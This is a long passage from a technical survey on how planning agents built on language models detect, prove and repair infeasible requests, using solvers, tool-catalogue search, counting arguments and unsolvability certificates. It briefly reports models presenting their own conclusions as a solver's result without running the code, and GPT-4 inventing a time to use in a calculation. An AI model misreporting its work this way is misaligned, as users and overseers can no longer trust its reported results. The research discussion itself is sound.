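Asking a model for faster code can introduce further errors. When Wang and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-V3.2 and the solver library OR-Tools, the share of instances solved correctly fell from 43.9% to 36.5%. They traced such declines partly to limits that the model had placed on variables without checking. A limit that is too tight excludes valid solutions, possibly all of them. For GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share solved correctly changed by less than one percentage point.

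In *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, language models presented their own conclusions as a solver's without running the code. When the researchers ran it, the solver returned a different answer. An agent that reports a proof of infeasibility should therefore attach the solver's output.

Translating the request again is a partial check on a verdict of infeasibility. NL2Plan can produce different descriptions of the same task even when the language model's temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero. If a second translation leads to a plan that meets the original request, the first verdict was wrong. If both translations are found infeasible, the evidence is weaker, because the model can repeat its mistake, as Mistral-Large did with shared rooms.

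### A fixed set of constraints

Writing the constraints in advance and letting the language model fill in only the details of the request can also reduce translation errors. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 trips from the TREK benchmark. In each trip, a flight, hotel or attraction in an accepted itinerary becomes unavailable. The itinerary can be repaired in 375 cases, but not in the other 125, because the traveller insists on the hotel that is no longer available.

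The language model extracts the requirements in a single call, and a fixed Z3 program searches for a new itinerary. The results depended on the model:

| Language model | Infeasible cases recognised | Feasible cases repaired | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 96.0% | 5.1 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 98.4% | 88.5% | 4.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.0% | 90.1% | 3.3 s |

This is much faster than having the model write the code, although the tasks differ from those in Hao and colleagues' experiments. But the model can still pass the wrong requirements to a fixed program. DeepSeek missed 40 of the 125 infeasible cases in this system, yet recognised all 125 when it edited the itineraries directly. One possible reason is that its summaries left out the required hotel, so Z3 could book another. Some of the 40 may also have been malformed outputs, which counted as failures.

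The 125 cases are a narrow test, because an agent can settle each one by checking whether a named hotel is still available. Yuan and colleagues point out that recognising this conflict is not a general proof of infeasibility. Their program also checks at most 25 combinations of flights, hotels and other resources, so it can miss a feasible plan.

### Repairing an infeasible request

TravelPlanner has at most a handful of infeasible requests, so Hao and colleagues created their own. UnsatChristmas is a set of 39 requests for international trips in Christmas week of 2023, with ten possible cities and flight data from Google Flights. The requests fail because there is no suitable non-stop flight, airline or attraction, or because the budget is too low. Of these requests, 27 have at least two of these problems. The researchers also modified 12 requests from TravelPlanner's training set to make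 them infeasible.

When Z3 returns a core, the language model can look up more data before it suggests a change. In one example, the core shows that the first journey has no valid flight. The model confirms that there are no flights between St. Petersburg and Rockford, searches for cities the user can reach, and proposes one of them as the new destination. If the user agrees, the model updates the code and runs Z3 again.

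The researchers simulated several kinds of user. One accepts every suggestion, while each of the others refuses to change one particular thing, such as the budget or the destination. A repair succeeds if the system finds a feasible plan within the allowed number of rounds. The success rates, averaged over the simulated users, were:

| Version of the system | UnsatChristmas | Modified TravelPlanner |
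|---|---|---|
| Full system, 20 rounds | 81.6% | 91.7% |
| Full system, 10 rounds | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| User gives no reasons for refusing | 70.8% | 70.9% |
| Language model does not see the core | 63.7% | 80.0% |
| No solver | 25.2% | 25.0% |

The solver made the largest difference, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. Without it, the language model had to propose all its changes at once, whereas the full system could check one change before trying another. The gap of more than 50 percentage points includes the benefit of these extra attempts. The value of the core is also uncertain on the modified TravelPlanner requests, because with 12 requests and five simulated users, a difference of five percentage points is only three of 60 trials.

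The system often needs several rounds because one unsatisfiable core may not include every conflict. If a trip has neither a suitable airline nor a large enough budget, fixing the first problem still leaves the second. On UnsatChristmas, the system repaired 63.7% of the requests within three rounds and 74.8% within five.

Users who refused to raise the budget were the hardest to satisfy. Even with 20 rounds, the system found a plan for only 61.5% of their UnsatChristmas requests, though the language model may have failed to suggest a workable change for the rest.

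For the budget-conscious users, successful repairs took an average of 2.22 rounds. Each round cost $0.65, and the language model took 33.68 seconds to make a suggestion and update the code. A typical repair therefore cost about $1.44 and took about 75 seconds, not counting Z3's running time.

### Which constraint to relax

If a core is minimal, relaxing any one of its constraints far enough resolves that conflict. Logic alone does not determine which constraint the user would rather give up. Hao and colleagues' system suggests a change and waits for the user's reaction, and this process can take many rounds.

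In *AWARE-US*, Kurmaz (2026) tried to infer from the conversation which constraint to relax. The benchmark has 120 infeasible searches of a car catalogue. A language-model agent asks a simulated buyer about desired features, such as price, year and fuel consumption. The buyer answers according to a written persona that the agent does not see. Each constraint has a hidden weight, and the agent should relax the one with the lowest weight.

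Kurmaz compared three ways of estimating these weights. Local weighting scores each constraint right after the buyer answers a question about it. Global weighting scores all the constraints at the end of the conversation. In pairwise ranking, the model repeatedly picks which of two constraints matters more. The baseline imitates Hao and colleagues' method by checking feasibility and then making a small change, without considering the buyer's preferences.

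In 40 of the searches, four constraints conflict and dropping any one of them leaves at least one car. With the language model Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Method | Conflict missed | Right constraint relaxed | Right car recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver-style baseline | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Local weighting | 0.0% | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| Global weighting | 12.5% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Pairwise ranking | 30.0% | 12.5% | 10.0% |

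Dropping one of the four constraints at random would be right 25% of the time. Local weighting did clearly better than that with Qwen3-8B, but scored only 25.0% with Gemma-2-9B and 20.0% with Llama-3-8B. The baseline is also weaker than the system it imitates, because users of Hao and colleagues' system can reject a suggestion.

All of the searches were infeasible, but the column for missed conflicts shows that 30% of them appeared feasible with pairwise ranking because the agent had not recorded every constraint correctly. In those cases, the agent recommended a car that could not meet all of the buyer's requirements, which is a form of false continuation.

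Another 40 searches become feasible only if one particular constraint is dropped. The baseline relaxed that constraint in 14.6% of cases, and global weighting relaxed it in 65.9%. These searches are a poorer test of whether the agent understands the buyer, because it could find the right constraint by removing each one in turn and checking the catalogue.

Kurmaz also trained Qwen3-8B on part of the benchmark. On 25 held-out searches, training raised the share in which global weighting relaxed the right constraint from 40% to 56%. With local weighting, the share of correct car recommendations rose from 36% to 48%. These gains amount to four and three more successes, so a larger test could give quite different results.

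Other systems leave the choice to the user. In *A Negotiation-Aware Hybrid LLM Framework for Intent Interpretation and Service Discovery* (2026), a language model proposes at least one way to resolve each conflict, preferring the smallest change, and the user decides which to apply. *Trip+* (2026), a benchmark for travel agents, allows an agent to declare that there is no solution only if the evidence proves a conflict and the user has allowed such an answer, for example by ruling out any change to the earlier constraints. Otherwise the agent has to ask which constraint it can relax.

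Users may not know their preferences until they see what is available. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, had agents revise travel requests by consulting a simulated user who could answer at most ten questions or react to example plans. They scored each revised request by how well the plans it allowed matched those the user would accept. On a 100-point scale, agents that showed plans scored higher than agents that asked about preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11.2 points this way, and Gemini 3.6 Flash gained 9.7.

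The original requests in that experiment were all feasible, but an agent could use the same approach after the solver proves a request infeasible. For the $900 trip, it could let the traveller choose between the full three days for $1,000, including $60 for meals, and a shorter trip with one hotel night. The shorter trip would cost $780 before meals if both nights of the original stay cost the same.

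## Certifying from a tool catalogue that no sequence of calls can work

Hao and colleagues' travel planner has to look up flights, rooms and restaurants before Z3 can prove a request infeasible. If a request is infeasible because a tool is missing, an agent can prove it from its tool descriptions alone. CGAP, the system described in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026), translates its tool catalogue into a planning task and searches for a plan before it calls any tool. If the search covers every reachable state without meeting the goal, no sequence of calls that the system allows can complete the request.

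### From tool descriptions to actions

Each tool in the catalogue has a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which lists its parameters and marks the required ones. Some tools also have a return schema, which lists the fields in their output. CGAP turns each tool c into an action a by a fixed rule, without a language model:

pre(a) = {Available(p) : p is a required input of c}

add(a) = {Available(p) : p is an output of c}

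Available(p) means that the user's messages or a tool's response provides some value for the field p. Developers can add further preconditions and effects by hand, including facts that an action deletes.

In the paper's main example, a user wants next Monday's forecast for both Paris and Nice, plus Tuesday's forecast for Nice. The catalogue has three tools:

| Tool | Required inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
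| lookup_city | city | coordinates |
| resolve_date | day | date |
| forecast | coordinates, date | weather |

A language model reads the request and lists the results the user wants, here three forecasts, without planning the steps that lead to them. CGAP gives each result i its own goal, Success(i), and its own copy of the forecast action, the only action that can achieve that goal. The initial state contains Available(city) and Available(day) because the user named cities and days.

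CGAP then runs a breadth-first search, which examines all states one action away from the start, then all states two actions away, and so on. It finds a five-action plan with one city lookup, one date resolution and three forecasts. Carrying out this plan takes seven calls, because Paris and Nice need separate lookups, and Monday and Tuesday need separate date resolutions. The plan is shorter because the state records only that coordinates are available, not which city they belong to. During execution, a language model proposes the two extra calls, and an ordinary program called the runtime checks them before they run.

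### Removing the city lookup

Suppose the catalogue no longer contains lookup_city. In the initial state, the only applicable action is resolve_date, which leads to a second state where a date is also available. The forecast actions still lack coordinates, so the only applicable action there is resolve_date again, which leads back to the same state. The search has now expanded both reachable states, meaning that it has tried every applicable action in each. Neither state contains the goals, so the search returns NOPLAN.

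This verdict requires no tool calls and at most three language-model calls: one to read the request, one to correct the reading if necessary, and one to write the reply. If CGAP executes a plan, a single user message can take up to 67 language-model calls, because CGAP allows 32 decisions per message and each may need a second call to verify the result.

The search detects a missing tool only if the tool supplies an input for something else. If the forecast tool itself is missing, no action could achieve the user's goals, and the language model should list the request as unresolved. That conclusion rests on the model's judgement and is not a proof.

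NOPLAN can also mean that the user has left something out. If someone asks for Monday's weather without naming a city, Available(city) is missing from the initial state and no tool supplies it. The search returns NOPLAN even with the full catalogue, but the request is underspecified, so the agent should ask for the city. A user could also make up for a missing lookup tool by typing in the coordinates. The verdict therefore depends on both the tools and what the user has said so far.

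### NOPLAN and LIMIT

The search keeps a queue of states found but not yet expanded. It takes the first state from the queue and returns a plan if that state contains all the goals. Otherwise it expands the state and adds any new states to the queue. If the queue is empty, it returns NOPLAN. If it has already expanded 2,048 states and the next one is not a goal state, it returns LIMIT. LIMIT is a search failure and does not show whether a plan exists.

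A long but simple request can reach this limit. Twelve forecasts have 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of finished and unfinished results, and a breadth-first search has to expand the 4,095 incomplete ones before it reaches the complete one. The search would return LIMIT even though a 14-action plan exists. It would also return LIMIT for a request with eleven possible forecasts and one impossible result, so LIMIT would not show that this request is infeasible.

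If no action deletes a fact, a test that needs much less computation is enough. Facts then only accumulate, so a program can repeatedly apply every applicable action and keep all the resulting facts until nothing new appears. If a goal is still missing, no plan exists, and otherwise one does. For twelve forecasts, this takes three rounds. In three of the four benchmarks in Shrestha and colleagues' experiments, no action deletes a fact. Where actions do delete facts, the test ignores the deletions, so it can still prove infeasibility but not feasibility. The test would also help explain a refusal, since it shows which inputs never become available.

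NOPLAN applies to the request as a whole. If the tools can supply one requested result but lack an input for another, the search returns NOPLAN and CGAP stops without delivering either. Testing each result separately would show which ones the tools can still supply.

### Why NOPLAN rules out every accepted execution

The search considers abstract actions, but the agent makes concrete calls for particular cities and dates. Its language model may also generate calls that are not in any plan. By Proposition 2(c) in the paper, no execution that the runtime would accept can complete the request after NOPLAN.

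First, NOPLAN means that the abstract task has no plan. The search returns NOPLAN only when its queue is empty, so it has expanded every state it found. Because it started from the initial state and recorded all successors of each expanded state, it found every reachable state. If any of them had contained the goals, the search would have returned a plan. This holds for any limit, because a search that reaches the limit returns LIMIT instead.

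Second, any execution that completed the request would yield a plan. This follows from four rules that the runtime enforces:

- A call may run only if its action's preconditions hold in the current state.
- A successful call makes only the tool's declared outputs available.
- A successful call removes every fact that its action deletes, and adds no other facts beyond the declared ones.
- A failed call may remove facts but adds none.

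We can turn any execution that completes the request into a sequence of abstract actions by leaving out the failed calls and replacing each successful call with its abstract action. For example, the lookups for Paris and Nice both become lookup_city. Let x be the set of facts that the runtime has recorded at some point in the execution, and y the set of facts that hold in the planning task after the corresponding actions. At the start, x = y. Each successful call adds at most the facts that its action adds and removes at least those that its action deletes, while a failed call adds nothing. So x remains a subset of y throughout.

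Preconditions only require facts to be present, never absent, so an action whose preconditions hold in x is also applicable in y. At the end, x contains all the goals, so y does too, and the abstract actions form a valid plan. If the search has shown that no abstract plan exists, no such execution is possible.

Planning research has an older counterpart to this argument. Yang, Tenenberg and Woods show in *Abstraction in Nonlinear Planning* that, for a certain type of abstraction, every detailed solution has a structurally similar abstract one.

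CGAP returns only the verdict, but the states its search visited form a certificate that a separate program could check. In the example without the city lookup, the program would confirm that the initial state is one of the two, that neither contains the goals, and that no action leads from them to any other state. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert tested such certificates on much larger tasks in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*. One version of Fast Downward recognised 212 tasks as unsolvable and produced certificates for 136 of them within 30 minutes and 2 GiB of memory each. A separate checker, with up to four hours per task, verified 123 of those certificates.

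### Infeasibility that depends on values

The catalogue contains a finite list of field names, though nobody can list in advance all the values a tool might return. CGAP tracks only whether each field is available, which gives it a finite planning task that it can search before the first call.

However, the search misses any infeasibility that depends on values. For example, the trip with a $900 budget needs flights and a hotel that cost at least $940. Given tools for finding and booking flights and hotels, the search still finds a plan, because the state can record that a price is available but not that it is $320. The agent then starts to carry out the plan. CGAP passes the budget to a language model that verifies each result, but this happens after the call and cannot undo a booking. The agent could spend $620 on two flights before discovering that the remaining $280 doesn't cover the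 hotel.

To detect the problem earlier, the agent has to look up prices before booking anything, then add up the minimum prices or run a solver. A cost certificate like those in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* would also require a model that includes each action's cost.

Rules that depend on the state of a database cause the same difficulty. In the retail part of τ²-bench, one of the benchmarks in the experiments, simulated customers ask an agent to change or return orders, and the agent may cancel an order only if it is still pending. CGAP's planning task does not include this rule, so the search finds an abstract plan for cancelling a delivered order. When the tool rejects the call, no facts change, and the search finds a plan again. The runtime blocks an identical retry, but the attempt continues until the language model stops it or has used its 32 decisions.

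Developers can add values by hand if there are only a few. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with tools for messages, reminders and similar tasks. Some of the tools work only if a setting such as mobile service is on. Shrestha's team represented "on" and "off" as two separate facts and wrote rules for the tools that depend on them. Doing the same for every possible price would not be practical.

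Ignoring values can even hide a missing tool. ToolSandbox has a tool that returns the user's current location. If the weather catalogue contained this tool but no city lookup, the search would find a plan that gets the current location, resolves a date and requests three forecasts. All the inputs would be available, but the coordinates would be for the wrong place. The verifier should reject these forecasts, but only after the agent has made the calls.

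### Outputs missing from the catalogue

Merging cities or leaving out prices makes the abstract task easier than the real one, so it cannot cause a false NOPLAN. If a tool has an undeclared output, however, the search can return a false NOPLAN because it does not include something the tool provides.

Real catalogues often don't specify what their tools return. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, requires an input schema for every tool but makes the output schema optional. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions of 1,856 MCP tools from 100 software projects. All had an input schema, but only 234 (12.6%) had an output schema.

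If there is no usable return schema, CGAP infers the outputs from the tool's name and documentation. When a name begins with a verb such as "get", "lookup" or "resolve", the words after the verb become the output field. This works for resolve_date, which returns a date. But lookup_city would get the output "city" instead of the coordinates it returns. Unless the documentation connected the lookup to the forecast's inputs, the search would return NOPLAN for a request the tools can satisfy, and the agent would commit a false abstention. Field names must also match exactly, so "lat" does not count as "latitude" unless a developer has listed the two as equivalent.

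Proposition 2(c) still holds in these cases, because the runtime does not treat undeclared outputs as available either. The proposition guarantees only that CGAP cannot complete the request, and another agent with the same tools might succeed. CGAP logs cases where it ignores an undeclared output, which could help developers correct the catalogue. But if NOPLAN comes before the first call, there are no responses to log.

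The verdict can also become outdated. Under the Model Context Protocol, the list of tools may change and may depend on the user's permissions, so the agent has to repeat the search when the list changes.

### Replacing the search with a language model

Shrestha and colleagues also tested a version of CGAP in which a language model writes the abstract plan from the same goals, initial state and actions that the search receives. The runtime checks the plan and allows one correction. If the plan is still invalid, the attempt ends with the status INVALIDPLAN. This is a search failure, so it does not prove that the request is infeasible.

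With gpt-oss-20b, 23% of attempts ended this way, compared with 19% for Qwen3-32B and 4% for GPT-5 mini. All three models worked on the same benchmark tasks, so the large differences suggest that the models, rather than infeasible requests, caused most of the invalid plans. However, each model also interpreted the requests, so the three did not always solve the same planning tasks.

Across four benchmarks and three language models, CGAP scored 5.1 to 28.9 points higher than a plain agent that calls tools in a loop. In ToolSandbox scenarios that withhold a needed tool, its average score with gpt-oss-20b was 63.6 out of 100, compared with 34.2 for the plain agent. But the version with a language-model planner, which cannot certify anything, still scored 55.8, so most of this gain came from parts of the system other than certification. One of them may be the rule that every argument must have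 a source. In an example from Lu and colleagues, GPT-4 had no tool for looking up the current time, so it made up a time and used it in a calculation.

With gpt-oss-20b, CGAP used 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens per task as the plain agent. The search uses no tokens, so the extra ones come from the language-model calls around it. Giving the plain agent a similar number of tokens to check its own work raised its scores by only 3.0 to 6.1 points.

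CGAP's search ended in NOPLAN or LIMIT in 11% of attempts, but Shrestha's team did not measure how often each occurred. They acknowledge that the practical value of the certificate is therefore unknown. The causes of these failures may include missing tools, details that the user left out, undeclared outputs and searches that reached the limit. It would be right to tell the user that the request is infeasible only if a tool was missing.

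## A job-allocation test where counting proves infeasibility and search times out

CGAP's search can detect a missing tool but not a shortage, because its planning task doesn't record how many units of a resource exist. In *Reconfigurable Action Theories*, Ji (2026) gave a solver planning tasks with one workspace too few. With up to ten jobs, the solver proved that no plan exists, but it timed out with twelve or more. Comparing the number of workspaces needed with the number available proves that every one of these tasks is infeasible.

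### The experiment

Ji's paper introduces a formal language for agent harnesses, the software that gives a language model its tools and runs its tool calls. In this language, an action can change which actions are available later by loading or unloading a component. A program translates each task into answer set programming, a form of logic programming, and the solver clingo searches for a plan of a given length.

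In the allocation tasks, the agent must assign each of n jobs to its own workspace. There are r workspaces, none of them loaded at the start. At each step, the agent either loads a workspace or assigns the next job to a loaded workspace that no job has used yet. It cannot unload a workspace.

If r = n, a plan consists of n loads and n assignments. For the infeasible tasks, Ji set r = n − 1 and had clingo look for a plan with 2n − 1 actions. Each task ran three times, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per run:

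| Jobs | Workspaces | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 8 or 10 | 3, 5, 7 or 9 | 12 | Proved infeasible (median of 134.95 s for ten jobs) |
| 12, 14 or 16 | 11, 13 or 15 | 9 | Timeout |

Feasible tasks were much easier for clingo. With 20 jobs and 20 workspaces, it found a plan in a median of 2.19 seconds. The input had more than twice as many rules as that of any infeasible task, so input size does not explain the timeouts.

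Every assignment uses up a workspace, so n − 1 workspaces allow at most n − 1 assignments. No plan of any length can therefore assign all n jobs.

The agent can carry out at most n − 1 loads and n − 1 assignments, or 2n − 2 actions in total, so no sequence of 2n − 1 actions exists, whatever the goal. Ji points this out and concludes that the times do not isolate the cost of checking the allocation goal.

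### Why a solver can miss a simple count

The argument uses the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. A solver that works through the cases one by one does not use the fact that all the holes are alike. With n pigeons and n − 1 holes, it can try all (n − 1)! ways of placing the first n − 1 pigeons, each of which leaves no hole for the last. That makes 362,880 cases for ten pigeons and about 1.3 trillion for 16.

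When a partial assignment leads to a contradiction, modern solvers derive a new constraint that also rules out similar assignments, so they avoid checking many of these cases. These derivations mainly use a rule called resolution, by which "A or x" and "B or not x" together imply "A or B". But every resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with the number of pigeons, so trying the cases in a better order cannot avoid that growth. According to *Exponential Resolution Lower Bounds for Weak Pigeonhole Principle and Perfect Matching Formulas* (2019), such lower bounds on proof size date back to 1985, and variants of the pigeonhole formulas measure how well a proof system can count approximately.

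Drescher, Tifrea and Walsh (2010), in *Symmetry-breaking Answer Set Solving*, measured the effect with clasp, the solver on which clingo is built. They also tested a preprocessor that looks for symmetries, such as swapping two holes, and adds constraints to exclude equivalent assignments. For example, one can require the first pigeon to take the first hole without losing any real possibility. The running times in seconds, excluding the preprocessor's own time of under half a second, were:

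| Pigeons | No symmetry breaking | Partial symmetry breaking | Full symmetry breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 13 | 53.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 14 | 448.98 | 1.73 | 0.04 |
| 15 | over 600 | 3.02 | 0.04 |
| 17 | over 600 | 130.87 | 0.10 |

The pigeonhole effect probably explains much of the search time in Ji's experiment too. But Ji's tasks also involve a sequence of steps, and the paper does not compare other encodings or solvers, so it is unclear how much symmetry breaking would help.

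A short counting argument proves that n jobs cannot fit in n − 1 workspaces. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if job i uses workspace j, and 0 otherwise. Each job needs a workspace, so Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≥ 1 for every i. Adding these n inequalities shows that the sum of all the xᵢⱼ is at least n. Each workspace takes at most one job, so Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every j. Adding these n − 1 inequalities shows that the same sum is at most n − 1, which is a contradiction.

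The cutting planes proof system, which works with linear inequalities, has polynomial-length proofs of the pigeonhole principle. However, *On Tackling the Limits of Resolution in SAT Solving* (2017) reports limited success in building this kind of reasoning into practical satisfiability solvers. An agent can avoid the difficulty by doing the count itself before it calls a solver.

### Cheap tests before the search

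The count is a necessary condition for any plan. Like a relaxation, such a test can prove a request infeasible, but passing it does not in general prove the request feasible.

Suppose a test takes time c and proves a share p of all requests infeasible, and searching for a plan for one of these would take time S. Running the test first saves time on average if c < pS. With a search limit of 1,200 seconds, a count that takes a millisecond is worthwhile even if it proves only one request in a million infeasible. If there are several tests and their results are independent, the agent should run them in increasing order of c/p. In practice, this often means starting with the fastest.

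Counts and budget bounds usually need only one pass through the data, but a total can hide a shortage within a group. Suppose there are four jobs and four workspaces, but two of the jobs need a graphics processor and only one workspace has one. The totals match, but counting only the two graphics jobs and the workspaces that suit them reveals the shortage. By Hall's theorem, every job can have its own suitable workspace exactly when each group of k jobs has at least k suitable workspaces between them. Standard matching algorithms check this without listing all the groups. Passing this test proves that a pure allocation problem is feasible, but a request that also has rules about order or timing can still be infeasible.

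A budget bound adds up the least that each unavoidable step can use, as with the minimum prices for the $900 trip. The budget can also be a resource such as battery charge. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (Sarwar and Ray, 2025) describes a rover with 10 units of charge that has to collect two samples and reach its base. Mountains and craters block so many routes that every plan must pass through the same seven cells in the same order. Crossing a cell uses one unit, or two where the rover takes a sample and three on a slope. The paper's analysis shows that the battery runs out before the rover reaches the sixth of these cells, so the user also learns where the plan fails.

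Finding a good bound can be difficult, but language models can help. In *LeanPlan* (2026), they write functions that estimate the remaining cost of a plan and prove in the proof assistant Lean that the estimates are never too high. Each proof covers only a certain class of tasks, so a program first checks that the task belongs to that class. In the blocks domain, for example, no block may initially rest on two others. An estimate that exceeds the budget at the start would prove the request infeasible.

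The delete-relaxation test from the previous section, which ignores deletions, can prove that a necessary fact is unreachable. If two locked rooms each contain the other's key, the robot can never pick up either key, even when deletions are ignored, so the task is infeasible.

If the robot can fetch the spare key only by going somewhere from which it cannot return, the task is still infeasible. But the relaxed version keeps the fact that the robot is at its old position even after it moves, so the robot can hold the spare key and stand at the door, and the test passes. The test also passes in Ji's allocation tasks, because assigning a job in the relaxed version doesn't use up the workspace, and one workspace can serve every job. Passing the test therefore doesn't show whether there are enough workspaces.

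A linear relaxation treats the number of times each action occurs as an unknown, allows fractions, and requires that the plan use no more of any resource than is available. Algorithms can solve the resulting linear inequalities in polynomial time. This detects the missing workspace without anyone programming the count, because adding the inequalities produces the contradiction.

Even if the relaxation has a solution, that solution may require fractions of an action. Suppose three jobs need 2 GB of memory each and there are two machines with 3 GB each. The relaxation places one and a half jobs on each machine, but each machine has room for only one whole job. A linear relaxation that only counts actions also ignores their order. It can accept the two locked rooms because it lets the robot collect both keys without specifying which it collects first. The delete relaxation and the linear relaxation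 therefore each detect a conflict that the other misses.

The local consistency test from Bäckström's team uses projection, which keeps only a few variables of the task and ignores the rest. In one of their examples, several agents move on a grid, and every tile that an agent visits becomes impassable for the others. A wall with a gap one tile wide separates the agents from their goals. The team notes that projecting onto two agents is enough to show a conflict, however many agents there are. Their program took 61.5 seconds to recognise this task as infeasible.

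This test works poorly when there are n jobs and only n − 1 workspaces. Suppose the description has one variable per job and one per workspace. A projection that leaves out a workspace lets every job use it, and one that leaves out a job has a plan because the other n − 1 jobs fit. The only projection without a plan is therefore the whole task, with all 2n − 1 variables. For 16 jobs, that is 31 variables, whereas the largest projection in Bäckström's experiment had seven.

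A local check may also be redundant before certain solvers. *Local consistency and SAT-solvers* shows that, for constraint problems, clause-learning solvers can find in expected polynomial time any conflict that a related check of fixed size can detect. A count is more useful with these solvers because it covers a case they handle badly.

Other infeasible tasks need an argument designed for them. In the sliding-tile puzzle with 15 numbered tiles, half of all starting positions have no solution. *Detecting Unsolvability Based on Parity Functions* explores a general form of the argument that proves this. If a quantity is odd at the start and even at the goal, and no action changes its parity, the goal is unreachable. Checking the parity takes a fraction of a second, while about 10¹³ positions are reachable from any start. If the parities match, a general planning task may still be infeasible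 for another reason.

### Proving unsolvability in classical planning

Tests like these became a separate research topic because planners designed to find plans are often poor at proving that none exists, as in Bäckström's experiment. On the one task that the ordinary planners recognised as infeasible, an unguided breadth-first search was considerably faster than the planners that use estimates to steer towards the goal. The researchers saw this as support for their view that such estimates are often a hindrance when no plan exists.

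The Unsolvability International Planning Competition of 2016 focused on these proofs. A planner had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory to answer "solvable", "unsolvable" or "unknown", and earned points only for recognising unsolvable tasks. The organisers asked for sets that mixed solvable and unsolvable tasks with no obvious difference in wording. They also asked for some of the solvable tasks to be hard, which would expose a planner that answered "unsolvable" whenever its search failed.

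*Fast Downward Aidos* (Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues, 2016) describes three competition planners that each combine several techniques. According to the later code release, *Fast Downward Aidos* (2020), all three proved more tasks unsolvable than any other competitor. Another entry, *Fast Downward Dead-End Pattern Database* (Pommerening and Seipp, 2016), used projections during the search as well, to discard every state whose projection has no path to the goal.

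If a planner supplies a certificate for a shortage, the proof format affects how long it is. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* uses cutting planes, which handle linear arithmetic directly. The contradiction between n and n − 1 takes only a few lines in such a format, whereas a resolution proof would be exponentially long. VeriPB, an existing formally verified checker, can confirm the shorter proof.

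Certificates also reduce how much software the user has to trust. For tasks in which actions take time and can overlap, Wang and Abdulaziz use a fast, unverified search program. A verified checker then examines its output, so an error in the search program cannot lead to a false proof.

### Certificates for infeasible database queries

A certificate can be very small if the fault lies in a single step. *Feasible Plan Generation with Ambiguity-Boundedness in Cross-Model Query Processing* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2026) applies this idea to questions in ordinary language that involve several databases. One question might require a table of suppliers, a map and a collection of documents. If a question contains n conditions and the system can interpret each in k ways, there are up to kⁿ candidate plans.

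Each operation in a plan has labels for properties such as its data type, its coordinate system and the database that can run it. The system compares these labels with those of neighbouring operations. If they conflict, it produces a certificate that lists the smallest faulty section of the plan, the operation where the fault appears, the type of constraint and the conflicting values. In one example, a plan has to convert document numbers into supplier numbers, but the catalogue has no mapping between them, which anyone can verify by looking for it.

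For a single plan, these checks take time polynomial in the number of operations and connections. The system stores the sections that plans share only once, to avoid examining all kⁿ plans separately. In tests with synthetic data, it processed 100 plans of 25 operations each in 21 to 43 milliseconds, and 1,000 plans of 50 operations in 0.8 seconds. It removed 25% to 71% of the distinct operations as infeasible.

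Such a certificate rules out one way of answering the question. The request is infeasible only if every candidate fails and the candidates include every acceptable interpretation. Local checks can also miss a conflict. For example, two operations may need the same data in different coordinate systems, with no conversion available. Each operation has a compatible label when checked separately, but the data can have only one label. Dasgupta and Gupta acknowledge that constraints on the whole plan, such as a total budget, require a general solver.

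### Running a planner and a prover in parallel

A request that passes all the quick tests may still be infeasible. The agent can then run two programs at once, one looking for a plan and the other for a proof that none exists, and stop both when either succeeds. *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto, 2025) proposes this for robot arms that have to move without hitting anything. The usual planners for this task try random arm positions. They eventually find a path if there is one, but otherwise run until someone stops them.

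The prover divides the range of each joint into steps of, for example, 10 degrees to form a grid of possible arm positions. At first it treats every cell as free. It then samples positions, marks those in which the arm would hit an obstacle, and divides the remaining cells into connected regions. If the start and the goal are in different regions, no path exists on the grid. The prover does not need to find all the obstacles, because treating an unchecked cell as free can only make the task easier. But a grid that is too coarse may close a real narrow gap, so the researchers calculated a maximum step size for each scene and used smaller steps.

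On two infeasible scenes with a four-joint arm, the prover took between 25 and 136 seconds, depending on the grid. With an obstacle moved or removed to make a path possible, the planner found one in about 40 seconds in the first scene and 120 seconds in the second. The prover is also much faster than exhaustive search. On the first infeasible scene, replacing the division into regions with the standard search algorithm A* increased the time from 25–107 seconds to 650–11,000 seconds.

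Projection helps here too. Thomas and colleagues proved infeasibility for a seven-joint arm in under 50 seconds by considering only three joints, because the arm's third link already could not get past the obstacle. Choosing the right joints remains an open problem.

Running both programs at the same time requires a second processor. On a single processor, the agent can alternate between them in equal time slices, which takes about twice as long as running only the faster one. This slowdown is minor if the planner would otherwise never stop. But the prover may not finish either, for instance if it relies on a relaxation that has a solution. The agent then reaches its time limit without knowing whether the request is feasible.

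The prover's work is wasted when a request is feasible, as at least 97% of TravelPlanner's test requests are. An agent could reduce this waste by running the planner alone at first and starting the prover only if the planner is still searching after most feasible requests would have finished. In Ji's experiment, the planner solved even the largest feasible allocation task in about two seconds, so the prover could start after a few seconds.

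## Asking language models to recognise planning problems with no solution

Solvers and counting tests need a formal description of the task, which many agents don't have. If a language model could recognise an infeasible task just by reading it, the agent could decline the task before searching for a plan. Researchers have tested this mainly on formal planning problems, because an exact planner can establish in advance which tasks have a solution. In most of these tests, the models tried to solve the impossible tasks.

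### o1-preview and contradictory goals

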